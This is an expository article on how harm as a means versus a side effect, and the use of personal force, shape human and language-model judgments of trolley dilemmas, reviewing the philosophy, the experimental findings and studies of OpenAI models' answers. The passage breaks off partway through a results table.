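# Means, side effects and personal force in language models' judgments of moral dilemmas

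## What are the two distinctions, and which cases separate them?

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments in moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track, and someone can save them by doing something that kills one other person. Philippa Foot (1967) described the first version in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, in which the driver can steer onto a track where only one man is working. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) added several of the variants that people still argue about in *The Trolley Problem*. Psychologists later presented the cases to large numbers of ordinary people, and researchers now present them to large language models.

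Much of this work concerns two features of a killing. One is whether the death is the means of saving five others or a side effect of saving them. The other is whether the killer uses bodily force or some mechanism. People tend to judge the act more harshly when the death is the means, and also when the killer uses bodily force. To test whether a language model does the same, a researcher needs cases that differ in only one of these features, but the two best-known trolley cases differ in both.

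### Causal role and personal force

Harm is a means when the good result depends on it, and a side effect when the agent foresees it but it contributes nothing to that result. Thomson's test is to ask whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. If so, the harm is a side effect; if not, the plan uses that person.

Thomson offers this test only as a necessary condition for using someone. Her caution is justified, because the test is about whether the person is needed, not whether the harm to them is, as the definition requires. Suppose a switch needs two people to work it, and the man on the side track presses the second button just before the trolley hits him. Without him the five would die, but his death does not help save them. In the standard cases the victim contributes nothing except a body in the trolley's way, so the test gives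 the right answer.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned the same idea into a procedure a computer can run. The program represents the situation as a set of logical statements. It deletes every statement that mentions a person or thing involved in the harm, then checks whether the rescue still follows from the rest. If it doesn't, the harm counts as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect" because it stops being intuitive when the harm and the rescue involve the same object. For example, deleting a window leaves no window to break.

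Personal force is force that the agent's own muscles deliver to the victim, by hand or through a rigid object such as a pole. The term comes from *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009). Firing a gun at someone does not count, and neither does pulling a lever that drops a weight on someone, because an explosion or gravity supplies the force. The definition is a stipulation about mechanics, and the paper left open questions such as whether throwing counts and whether pulling is equivalent to pushing. The definition also excludes some acts that feel direct. In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, Greene (2016) points out that people recoil from firing even a fake gun at someone, although pulling a trigger is more like pressing a switch than like pushing.

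### The cases

In the switch case, the agent diverts a trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one man. His death is a side effect, because the five would still be safe if he weren't there. The agent also uses no personal force on him, since the agent touches only the switch.

In the footbridge case, the agent pushes a person off a bridge so that the person's body stops the trolley. In Greene and colleagues' version, the victim wears a heavy backpack and the agent is too light to stop the trolley by jumping, which rules out self-sacrifice. Without the victim, nothing would stop the trolley, so the harm is a means. The push uses personal force. In a variant, the agent pushes the victim with a pole.

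In the remote-push case, the agent uses a switch to open a trapdoor in the bridge, which drops the person into the trolley's path without a push. Philosophers had already considered similar cases. Thomson imagined wobbling a low handrail on which the man is leaning, and thought this no more permissible than shoving him. In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, the philosopher Frances Kamm (2013) imagines a device, operated by a button, that topples him. She uses the case to argue against the proposal that only an "up close and personal" push is wrong, and finds the mechanical version impermissible too.

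The loop case instead alters the switch case, making the harm to the victim a means of saving the five while the agent still only works a switch. The agent diverts the trolley onto a side track that leads back to the five, who survive only because the trolley hits a person there and stops. In the matching case, a heavy object sits on the loop just behind the victim. The trolley kills the victim, but the object stops it, so the death is again a side effect.

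The remaining combination is personal force with harm as a side effect. Greene and colleagues created it with the collision case, in which the victim is on a narrow footbridge between the agent and the switch that will turn the trolley. The agent has to run to reach the switch in time, and on the way knocks the victim off the bridge to his death. The death is a side effect because the collision does nothing to save anyone.

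| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a side effect | Switch case; loop with a heavy object behind the victim | Collision case |
| Harm as a means | Loop case; remote-push case | Footbridge case, by hand or with a pole |

Switch and footbridge are in opposite corners of the table because they differ in both causal role and personal force. If a respondent accepts the first and rejects the second, that contrast alone doesn't show whether the judgment depends on one feature, on both, or only on their combination.

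Other pairs of cases separate the two distinctions better, though not all equally well. The loop case and its heavy-object partner differ almost only in what stops the trolley. The pole version and a remote-push case with the switch right beside the victim differ mainly in who or what supplies the force. The switch and remote-push cases make a rougher comparison because they differ both in the victim's causal role and in whether the agent moves the trolley or the person. Greene and colleagues suspected that people see dropping someone onto the tracks as a further harm in itself.

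Their own experiment also shows how hard it is to find a well-matched case for the bottom right cell. They paired the collision with a version in which the agent deliberately pushes the victim out of the way to get to the switch, and they classed this as harm as a means because the plan needs the push. By the vanishing test, the harm is not a means, since the agent would be even better off if the bridge were empty. They concede that the plan does not strictly need the harm that follows and that the agent does not use the victim to stop the trolley. On the definitions above, this case belongs with the collision, and a difference between the two measures how people react to deliberate pushing.

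### Touch, distance and allowing

A push from close by usually involves touch as well as personal force, so the cases have to separate force from both touch and distance. In the pole case, the agent applies personal force with a pole, without touching the victim. To test distance, Greene and colleagues used two remote-push cases, one with the agent and switch next to the victim and one with both far away. Neither involves personal force or touch, so any difference between them comes from distance.

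They repeated the exercise with a speedboat that must shed weight to reach five drowning swimmers in time. The passenger who has to go cannot swim. In the three versions, the agent pushes the passenger out by hand, pushes the passenger out with an oar, or accelerates so sharply that the passenger tumbles off the back. Both pushes involve personal force, but only the push by hand involves touch. Accelerating involves neither, so it differs from the oar push in force but not in touch.

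The distinction between doing and allowing harm is separate from the other two. Personal force requires an act, but many acts, such as throwing a switch, kill without it. Harm that someone allows is also not always a side effect. Foot imagines people who leave a beggar unfed because they want his body for medical research. They merely let him die, but they intend his death. The driver who steers towards the man on the track does kill him, but without aiming at his death.

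Foot herself explained the driver's case with a related distinction. She argued that the driver must injure either five or one and should injure fewer, whereas a person who kills one to rescue five breaks a strict duty not to harm in order to meet a weaker duty to help. Thomson therefore replaced the driver with a bystander, who would let the five die by doing nothing but would not kill them, and judged that the bystander may still turn the trolley. She changed her mind in 2008. The agent in every case in the table can be such a bystander, who must choose between killing one and letting five die, so the contrast between killing and letting die cannot explain a difference between the cells.

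### Measuring the effects

The acceptance rate is the share of answers that endorse sacrificing the one to save the five. The means effect is the fall in that rate when harm changes from side effect to means and the kind of force stays the same. The force effect is the fall when personal force comes in and the causal role stays the same. With four cells, each effect has two values:

- means effect without force = rate(side effect, no force) − rate(means, no force)
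- means effect with force = rate(side effect, force) − rate(means, force)
- force effect for side effects = rate(side effect, no force) − rate(side effect, force)
- force effect for means = rate(means, no force) − rate(means, force)

Here is an invented respondent.

| Invented acceptance rates | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a side effect | 85% | 80% |
| Harm as a means | 65% | 30% |

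The means effect is 85 − 65 = 20 points without personal force and 80 − 30 = 50 points with it. The force effect is 85 − 80 = 5 points for side effects and 65 − 30 = 35 points for means. The interaction is how much one effect changes with the other factor. It is 30 points whether calculated from the means effects (50 − 20) or the force effects (35 − 5). An interaction of zero would mean that the two effects add up.

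Acceptance in the two famous cases, a side effect without force and a means with force, differs by 85 − 30 = 55 percentage points. A second respondent who accepts 85% of side-effect cases and 30% of means cases, with or without force, has the same gap but no force effect. A third who accepts 85% of cases without force and 30% of cases with it, whether the harm is a means or a side effect, has the same gap but no means effect.

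Averages can also mislead. A fourth respondent might be at 85% in three cells and 30% in the footbridge cell. Averaged over the table, the means effect and the force effect are each 27.5 points, which looks like two separate sensitivities, although neither feature makes any difference to this respondent without the other. A force effect is also hard to detect in a respondent that rejects nearly every sacrifice by remote push, because it can hardly reject more when personal force is added.

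### The doctrine of double effect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the moral distinction between means and side effect to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided they do not intend the killing. In Foot's modern version, people directly intend their ends and the means they choose to those ends. They intend what they merely foresee only "obliquely", a word she takes from Jeremy Bentham. Under the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes bring about by oblique intention what they may not directly intend.

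Catholic moral theologians broke this into conditions. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets all four:

1. The act in itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect does not produce the good one.
4. There is a reason grave enough, in proportion to the harm, for permitting the bad effect.

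Turning the trolley in the switch case meets all four conditions. Moving a trolley is morally indifferent in itself, the agent wants the five to live, the one death is not what saves them, and five people are saved while one dies. Pushing the man in the footbridge case also meets the fourth condition, but it fails the third because the collision with him is what saves the five. It therefore fails the second too, since the agent intends the collision as a means. It may also fail the first, if Thomson is right that shoving a person infringes his rights before any harm comes of it.

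Later writers have added requirements to the doctrine or made it less absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests an explicit duty to minimize the foreseen harm and look for less harmful alternatives. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require the net benefit to exceed a fixed threshold and the agent to prefer not being in the situation at all. The philosopher Warren Quinn made the doctrine a matter of degree, so harm from deliberately involving the victim in the plan needs a larger benefit to justify it. Quinn's version suits acceptance rates best because it predicts lower acceptance when the harm is a means than when it is a side effect, without predicting zero acceptance.

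Apart from the possible objection to shoving, none of these conditions concerns personal force. A respondent who followed only the doctrine would therefore show a means effect in both columns of the table and no force effect in either row. Many philosophers defend the distinction between means and side effects as a moral principle. Personal force also shapes intuitions, but people tend to regard it as morally irrelevant, according to Cushman and Greene (2011).

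A well-known problem for the doctrine is that it is hard to say how close to the agent's aim a harm must be to count as part of that aim. Foot describes explorers trapped in a flooding cave behind a fat man stuck in its mouth. They blast him out with dynamite and argue that they intended only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him, a defense nobody would accept. The footbridge case raises the same problem, because the agent needs the man's bulk to stop the trolley but does not need him to die. The workable convention for the trolley cases is to count being struck by the trolley as the harm.

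The doctrine also does not permit every side effect. Foot doubts that a hospital may make a gas that five patients need if the fumes will kill a sixth who cannot be moved, even though his death would help no one.

### The dispute over the loop

Thomson uses the loop case to object to any explanation that rests on using people. She argues that the agent may turn the trolley in the switch case, and that an extra stretch of track behind the victim cannot make "a major moral difference", so the agent may turn it in the loop case too. But in the loop case the agent needs the man on the track, just as a surgeon who cuts up one healthy patient to supply five others with organs needs that patient. Since the agent may turn the trolley and the surgeon plainly may not operate, needing the victim can't be what makes the surgeon's killing wrong. Thomson was aiming at Immanuel Kant's rule against treating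 people merely as means, but Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, explains that the case also counts against double effect, because its ban on harm as a means would forbid turning the trolley.

Thomson's original drawing has a flaw, because the five also shield the one. If they were absent, the trolley would come round the other way and hit him from behind. Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, credits Michael Costa with drawing attention to this and fixes it by stipulating that the trolley would continue harmlessly down the main line if the five were absent. The premise about the extra track is also open to doubt. Thomson admits that some people feel more discomfort about the loop, and Otsuka notes that respondents to one online survey split about evenly over a similar case.

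Kamm accepts that turning is permissible in the loop case but tries to show that intention still matters. Her doctrine of triple effect, set out in *Intricate Ethics* (2007), distinguishes doing something *because* an effect will occur from doing it *in order that* the effect occur. Suppose you want to give a party but wouldn't if you had to clean up alone. You expect your guests to feel indebted and help, so you give the party. You give it because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way.

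Kamm interprets the loop the same way. The agent turns the trolley to stop it hitting the five from the front. This creates a second problem, because the trolley would then come back at them from the other side, but the man's presence prevents that. The agent would not turn the trolley if he were absent, but Kamm denies that this proves an intention to hit him. Someone who intends a result will try another way to get it if the first fails. The agent in the loop need not be willing to give the trolley an extra push to make sure it hits the man, and could consistently turn it and then try to pull him clear. Foot had similarly observed that if the man in her case managed to cling to the tunnel wall, the driver would not jump down and kill him with a crowbar.

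Liao raises several objections to this. The agent has the same reason to keep the trolley from hitting the five from either direction, so treating the frontal collision as a separate problem is artificial. The tests for intention are also too demanding. If an enemy asks someone for nuts, and she passes them because she happens to notice that they will kill him, she intends his death even though she did not look for a way to kill him and has not resolved to try again. Even if the distinction between "because" and "in order that" holds, the agent still takes advantage of the man's presence on the track. The first objection seems strongest to me, since it is hard to imagine a rescuer whose goal is only to protect the five from a frontal collision.

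This disagreement makes one experimental result ambiguous. A respondent who accepts the loop case as readily as the version with the heavy object may be ignoring causal role altogether, or may care a lot about intention and agree with Kamm that the agent never intends the hit. A lower acceptance rate for the loop case is easier to interpret, because the switch, the track and the death are the same in both versions and only the victim's part in the rescue differs.

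A variant in Kamm's 2013 lectures reduces the ambiguity. The trolley and, independently, a deadly tractor threaten the five, and the diverted trolley hits a man whose body stops the tractor. Turning the trolley does not create the second threat, so Kamm's defence of turning in the loop case does not apply, and she suggests that turning may be impermissible. The remote-push case provides another check, because Kamm counts the toppled man as a mere means whether a hand or a button sends him over, so both sides of the dispute put the case in the same cell of the table. As already noted, its drawback is that the agent moves a person instead of a trolley.

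## How strongly do the distinctions shape human judgments?

People accept a death less readily when it is a means than when it is a side effect. This difference is large when the agent pushes the victim and small otherwise, and several experiments without a push did not find it. People also accept a killing less readily when the killer uses personal force, but mainly when the death is a means. These findings come from psychology experiments with online volunteers, students and passers-by, and researchers can compare language models' judgments with the figures from them.

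### One feature at a time

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, wrote pairs of stories that differ in a single feature. They analysed ratings from 332 volunteers on a website, most of them from the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom. Each volunteer rated 32 stories on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Six pairs tested the intention principle, the paper's term for the means effect. Six more tested a contact principle, which holds that harming someone by touching them is worse than harming them without touch. In these stories touch always comes with personal force.

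In one set of dilemmas, a runaway boxcar replaces the trolley. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge so that his body slows the boxcar. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man onto that track in front of it. Frank pushes the man off the bridge by hand. Participants rated Evan's act 0.50 points lower than Dennis's, and Frank's 1.07 points lower than Evan's.

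The half-point difference between Dennis and Evan is a means effect without personal force. Both Dennis and Evan drop a man from a bridge, so this comparison avoids the main drawback of comparing the switch case with the remote-push case. The full-point difference between Evan and Frank is a force effect for means, although it mixes force with touch. Causal role therefore accounts for about a third of the fall in ratings from Dennis to Frank, and the push accounts for the rest.

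The relative sizes of the two effects differed in other stories. Across six pairs of cases, the means effect ranged from 0.24 to 1.12 points and averaged 0.46, while the contact effect ranged from 0.10 to 1.07 and averaged 0.47. All six means effects and five of the six contact effects were statistically significant. Measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely the answers spread, five of the six means effects were below 0.3 and the sixth was 0.7. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Because the effects varied so much between stories, a single pair of cases can't show how much either feature matters.

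Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, asked for yes-or-no answers on the same website. About 5,000 people from 120 countries took part, though most came from English-speaking ones. The main analysis used only the first case that each person saw:

| Case | Judged permissible |
|---|---|
| Switch | 89% |
| Loop with a heavy object behind the victim | 72% |
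| Loop | 56% |
| Footbridge | 11% |

The two famous cases are 78 points apart, but the two loop cases, which differ in causal role and involve no force, are only 16 points apart. So causal role alone seems to explain a fairly small part of the 78-point gap.

Even the 16-point difference calls for some caution, because acceptance also falls by 17 points between the switch case and the loop with the heavy object, although both deaths are side effects and neither agent uses force. The loop cases have a more complicated track and came with a diagram, and in this version of the switch case the agent is a passenger on the train. Details unrelated to either distinction can apparently change answers as much as causal role does.

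### Touch and distance

Greene and colleagues recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and showed each of them one version of the footbridge case. Of these people, 154 judged a push by hand, 72 judged a push with a pole, 160 judged a trapdoor with the switch beside the victim, and 82 judged the same trapdoor with a distant switch. Everyone answered yes or no and then rated the act on a nine-point scale.

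Moving the switch away from the victim made no significant difference to the ratings (p = 0.74, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect). Using a pole instead of bare hands made no significant difference either (p = 0.23). But people rated the pole push 0.40 standard deviations lower than the trapdoor with the switch beside the victim (p = 0.006). In both versions the agent stands next to the victim without touching him, so personal force is the natural explanation.

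With a group of only 72, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of touch. The speedboat story, which 91 online volunteers judged on the seven-point scale, provides some further evidence that touch matters little. The average rating was 2.28 for the push by hand, 2.33 for the push with an oar and 3.3 for the sudden acceleration, so removing touch changed the rating by 0.05 points, while removing force changed it by about one. Greene and colleagues concluded that force rather than touch had produced the contact effect in the 2006 experiment.

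They also checked whether people objected to the push because they doubted it would work. They excluded 31 people who could not suspend disbelief, then asked the others what would probably happen in real life. Participants who expected a worse outcome than the one in the story gave lower ratings. The effect of force remained after adjusting statistically for these expectations. Disapproval may also have shaped the expectations, since someone who dislikes the act has a motive to predict that it will fail.

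### Force and causal role together

The death is a means in all four footbridge versions, so they can't show whether force matters for side effects. In a second experiment, Greene and colleagues gave each of 366 people one of four other cases: the loop case, the loop with the heavy object, the collision case, and the case in which the agent deliberately pushes the victim aside to reach the switch.

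Ratings of the loop, the loop with the object and the collision did not differ significantly. People found it about as acceptable to knock a man off a bridge while running to the switch as to divert the trolley onto him. Only the deliberate push received clearly lower ratings. The paper concludes that personal force matters only when the harm is a means.

The experiment supports half of this conclusion well. Comparing the collision with the loop and heavy object isolates the effect of force on judgments of side effects reasonably well, and no effect appeared. The other half, that force matters when harm is a means, depends on counting the deliberate push as harm as a means, which it isn't under the definitions used here. The pole and trapdoor cases are better evidence for that half.

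Greene and colleagues also reanalysed the 2006 ratings. They sorted the 19 stories in which the agent acts, leaving out those in which the agent merely lets harm happen, and averaged the ratings for each combination:

| Mean rating, 1 to 7 | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |
| Harm as a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |

The means effect is 0.67 points without force and 1.61 points with it, so the interaction is 0.94 points. Unlike in the loop experiment, the means effect without force is significant (p = 0.02). The force effect is 0.66 points for means and −0.28 points for side effects. Side-effect stories with force therefore scored slightly higher than those without it, but this difference was not significant.

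When causal role and force interact, there is no single correct way to divide the gap between the famous cases. If causal role changes first, the 1.33-point fall from the top left cell to the bottom right divides almost equally, with 0.67 points from causal role and 0.66 from force. If force changes first, the whole fall comes from the change in causal role.

Each cell contains only three to six stories, and the stories differ in more than force and causal role. The interaction only just reached significance (p = 0.04). *Moral judgment reloaded* (2014) offers some wider support. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues revised 46 dilemmas from the literature and found that judgments depended on personal force, intention and interactions among the factors they varied. They also varied who benefits from the sacrifice and whether the death was avoidable.

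### Does causal role matter without a push?

The loop pair is the most closely matched test of this question, and its results conflict. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) lists four experiments with yes-or-no answers. John Mikhail found 48% acceptance for the loop and 62% for the version with the object behind the victim, close to the 56% and 72% on the Harvard website. Aaron Zimmerman later found 89% for both cases, and May found 77% for both.

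One possible explanation is the wording. The loop story on the website first describes a heavy object on the side track, then reveals that the object is a man. The matching story describes a man standing in front of a heavy object. Waldmann and Dieterich (2007), in *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb*, suggested that likening a man to an object makes his cruel death easier to imagine, which could lower acceptance even if his causal role had no effect.

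They ran their own version with 123 students in Göttingen. A train is about to hit a bus with ten passengers, and an employee can divert it towards a bus with two. Students rated how strongly they recommended this on a scale from 1 to 6. The rating was 4.85 when the harm was a side effect and 4.74 when the track looped back and the bus was needed to stop the train. It fell to 3.73 in a third version, where instead of diverting the train the employee pushed a line of cars, which shoved the bus with two passengers into the train's path.

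Waldmann and Dieterich explain this by proposing that people follow whatever the agent moves and compare its path with and without the action. If the agent moves the train, people compare ten people being hurt with two being hurt. If the agent moves the two passengers, people compare those two being safe with those two being hurt, and pay less attention to the other ten. Waldmann and Dieterich call this narrowing of attention "intervention myopia".

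An earlier experiment with 56 students produced a very large difference, 1.71 standard deviations, across four stories about a train, a bomb, a virus and a torpedo. For example, students tended to approve of throwing a bomb onto a patio where it would kill one guest, but not of throwing a guest onto the bomb. But moving the victims in these stories also makes them a means, so the experiment can't show which of the two explains the difference.

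Other results suggest that moving the victim only partly explains people's judgments. In the collision case the agent knocks the victim off a bridge, yet people rated this about as highly as diverting the trolley. Evan and Dennis both drop a man from a bridge, yet people judged Evan more harshly. Still, the theory gives a reason to expect lower acceptance in the remote-push case than in the loop case, even though both use the victim as a means and neither involves personal force. Simply comparing the switch case with the remote-push case will therefore probably exaggerate the effect of using the victim as a means.

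Feltz and May pooled 101 published and unpublished studies, with 24,058 participants, to estimate the size of the effect. In studies without personal contact, the means effect averaged 0.41 standard deviations when different people judged the two cases. When the same people judged both, the average was 0.24 on a slightly different measure. With contact, the corresponding figures were 0.99 and 0.71.

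For yes-or-no answers in studies without contact, the odds of acceptance were about 2.2 times as high when the harm was a side effect as when it was a means. For example, acceptance could be 72% for a side effect and 54% for a means. For studies with contact, the paper gives an odds ratio of 19.48, but this lies outside the confidence interval reported for it. The middle of that interval corresponds to an odds ratio of about 7.

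The difference between studies with and without contact adds less evidence of an interaction than it seems to. Feltz and May counted a study as involving contact when the means case had contact and the side-effect case did not. Causal role and force therefore change together in these studies, as they do between the switch and footbridge cases. The gap between judgments of means and side-effect cases would be larger in such studies even if the two effects simply added up. Only the figures from studies without contact are useful for judging causal role on its own.

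Those figures point to an effect that is small but probably real. The failed loop experiments are weaker evidence against it than they first appear, because their intervals include effects as small as most of those in the 2006 experiment. In the meta-analysis, the 95% interval runs from −0.33 to 0.54 standard deviations for the Göttingen loop comparison and from −0.30 to 0.26 for the comparison by Greene and colleagues. The average of 0.41 is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.80, and results varied greatly between studies. Feltz and May note that the average could also combine two groups of people, one with a strong means effect and one with none.

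### Judgments that people cannot explain

Most people who judge harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect can't say that they are doing so. Cushman and colleagues asked participants why they had rated the two stories in a pair differently. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the stories that could account for the person's ratings, even if the experimenters had a different one in mind.

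| Share of explanations | Means or side effect | Contact or no contact |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 32% | 60% |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to justify the ratings | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference | 17% | 13% |

For comparison, 81% of explanations were sufficient when the stories contrasted harmful actions with harmful omissions. People could often identify physical contact as the difference between stories, but were reluctant to defend basing their judgments on it. One participant said they had probably been "fooled" because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man, and now found that view hard to justify. People were more often unable to give any explanation for judging means and side effects differently.

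Hauser and colleagues also found that most explanations were insufficient. Among usable explanations from 330 people who accepted the switch case and rejected the footbridge case, 30% were sufficient. The figure was 41% for people who had read some moral philosophy and 27% for the others. Very few people judged the two loop cases differently in one sitting, so the researchers contacted participants again after an average of 20 weeks and showed them the case they had not seen. Across the two sessions, 68 people accepted the side-effect version and rejected the other. Only 23 of them gave usable explanations, and three of those were sufficient.

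A sample of 23 is tiny, and the researchers also excluded blank answers and answers that added assumptions, such as that a man's body can't stop a train. They suspect that people invent these assumptions afterwards because they can't explain their judgments. But if some people imagined the scene that way while judging it, their answers weren't about means and side effects. The 2006 results are more reliable because they rest on 526 explanations over 18 pairs.

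Cushman and Young (2011) suggest how people could respond to a distinction without holding it as a rule. In their account, whether a harm is a means or a side effect changes how far people think the agent intended or caused it, and these non-moral judgments then feed into moral judgment. Someone could therefore condemn Evan more than Dennis because Evan seems to intend the man's death, without ever having considered a principle about means.

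### Other countries and other samples

The ranking of the famous cases by acceptability is very stable across cultures. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses in ten languages to the switch, loop and footbridge cases. In every country, acceptance was highest for switch, followed by loop and then footbridge. Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated Greene's design in 45 countries on all inhabited continents. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, reports that they found higher acceptance for switch than for footbridge in all 45.

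The level of acceptance is much less stable. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) reports that acceptance in the 42-country data was significantly lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which indigenous people from a remote valley in Papua favoured the greater good less than Canadians did. By contrast, *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021) reports high acceptance of sacrifice in a horticultural population in Nicaragua. Its introduction cites earlier acceptance figures of about four-fifths for pulling the lever and about half for pushing the man, compared with only 11% for the push on the Harvard website.

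Results from a recent Japanese sample fall between these figures. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83. Participants answered on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the upper three points as accepting the sacrifice. By this measure, 64.61% accepted it in the switch case and 26.92% in the footbridge case. The gap of about 38 points is half the size of the one on the Harvard website.

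The same participants then read a counterargument written by ChatGPT. About 32% changed sides in the switch case and 37% in the footbridge case. No comparison group received the arguments from a person, so the study can't isolate the influence of the AI. But many people evidently don't hold their first answer very firmly.

### What would count as human-like?

The direction and relative size of the differences are a better standard for comparing models with humans than any particular percentage. Human acceptance in the footbridge case ranges from 11% to about half, so matching one figure would prove little.

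| Comparison | What changes | Human result |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to footbridge | Causal role and force | Falls by roughly 30 to 78 points |
| Loop with object to loop | Causal role, without force | Falls by 0 to 16 points |
| Trapdoor switch beside the victim to pole | Force, with harm as a means | Falls by 0.40 standard deviations |
| Loop with object to collision | Force, with harm as a side effect | No significant change |
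| Pole to hands | Touch | No significant change |
| Near switch to distant switch | Distance | No significant change |

The corresponding order, from most to least accepted, is the switch case, the loop with the heavy object, the ordinary loop, the remote push and the footbridge case. The two loop cases may be equally accepted, and so may pushing by hand and pushing with a pole. The collision case belongs near the loop cases.

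The position of the remote push is less certain than the rest because it comes from comparing two experiments. People rated both trapdoor versions about 5 out of 9, roughly the same as the deliberate push in the second experiment. That push scored significantly below the loop. Greene and colleagues suspect that the drop is the cause.

A model could reproduce the 78-point gap between switch and footbridge and still differ from people in every other row. It might reject the collision as firmly as the footbridge push, or become more permissive as the switch moves further away. A comparison of models with people should therefore include the rows where human judgments did not change significantly, although the human samples in those rows are too small to rule out slight effects.

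A fair comparison between a model and separate groups of people also needs a fresh conversation for each case, because a model that sees two cases in one conversation may carry its first judgment over to the second. Only 5.8% of people who saw both loop cases in one session judged them differently, although the gap between separate groups was 16 points. Waldmann and Dieterich likewise found this carry-over in pilot work with people who saw both versions of a story.

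Even a close match in acceptance rates would not show what produces it. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (2020) describes the effects of both features as well supported, but examines which inclinations they change. Personal force might produce the same drop in acceptance by strengthening people's reluctance to harm the one, weakening their wish to save the larger number, or both.

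## Do models answer the switch and footbridge cases differently?

Most language models that researchers have tested accept pulling the lever more often than pushing the man, as most people do. The size of this gap depends on the model and on the wording of the question. In one experiment, the gap for a single model was 100 percentage points with one wording and 8 with another.

The gap is the acceptance rate in the switch case minus the acceptance rate in the footbridge case. Measuring it takes only two prompts, so it is the simplest evidence on how models judge these dilemmas. But it is easy to mismeasure because a model can refuse to answer, which few people did in the human experiments.

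### A thousand requests per case

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers straight away, with its reasoning model o1-mini, which works through a problem in intermediate text before answering. They sent each model 1,000 separate requests for each case. The switch prompt named the dilemma without describing it, asking, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" It then told the model to answer only yes or no and to state how many people would die, to check that it had understood. The footbridge prompt followed the same format, naming the "Footbridge Dilemma" and asking about pushing the person off the bridge.

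| Model and case | Yes | No | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, switch | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| o1-mini, switch | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| o1-mini, footbridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

An evasive answer discusses how hard the dilemma is without settling on yes or no. A refusal declines to discuss it at all.

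As a share of all requests, the gap is 41.5 points for GPT-4o and 59.1 for o1-mini. Pfeffer and colleagues were mainly interested in a different comparison. The reasoning model said yes more often in both cases, and they took this as evidence that ChatGPT was becoming more utilitarian, that is, more inclined to judge acts by their outcomes alone. But a model that judged by outcomes alone would have no gap, and whether o1-mini's gap is larger or smaller than GPT-4o's depends on which answers count:

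| Answers counted | Gap for GPT-4o | Gap for o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 41.5 | 59.1 |
| All except refusals | 42.2 | 39.4 |
| Only clear yes or no | 57.5 | 32.6 |

The direction of the gap is more certain than its size. Counting every evasion and refusal as a yes in the footbridge case and as a no in the switch case would still leave a gap of 30.5 points for GPT-4o and 18.6 points for o1-mini.

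Pfeffer and colleagues also remark that GPT-4o's split over the lever resembles the results of human surveys, but only the numbers are similar. A survey result of 41.5% means that some people said yes and others said no, whereas GPT-4o itself gave both answers to the same wording.

### Four wordings

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with the same version of GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models: GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model without reasoning, and the reasoning models o3-mini and o3. o3-mini replaced o1-mini, which OpenAI had retired. With the original prompts and 1,000 requests per case, all four models' answers to the two cases differed in the expected direction.

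| Model | Switch, yes | Footbridge, yes | Footbridge, refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 30.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.2% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 91.5 |
| o3-mini | 100.0% | 3.4% | 88.5% | 96.6 |
| o3 | 87.2% | 10.2% | 52.4% | 77.0 |

Himmelreich then tested the original wording and three variants, with 100 requests for each combination of model, case and wording. The reversed wording replaced "Yes or No" with "No or Yes". The described wording left out the name of the dilemma and described the scene and the consequences of each choice, but kept the question "Should I?" The permissibility wording kept the name but replaced "Should I?" with a question about whether the act was morally permissible.

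In this table, "unclear" combines evasions and refusals.

| Model | Wording | Switch: yes (unclear) | Footbridge: yes (unclear) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 14% (69%) | 0% (3%) | 14 |
| | Reversed | 14% (72%) | 0% (0%) | 14 |
| | Described | 100% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 100 |
| | Permissibility | 99% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Original | 100% (0%) | 7% (0%) | 93 |
| | Reversed | 88% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 88 |
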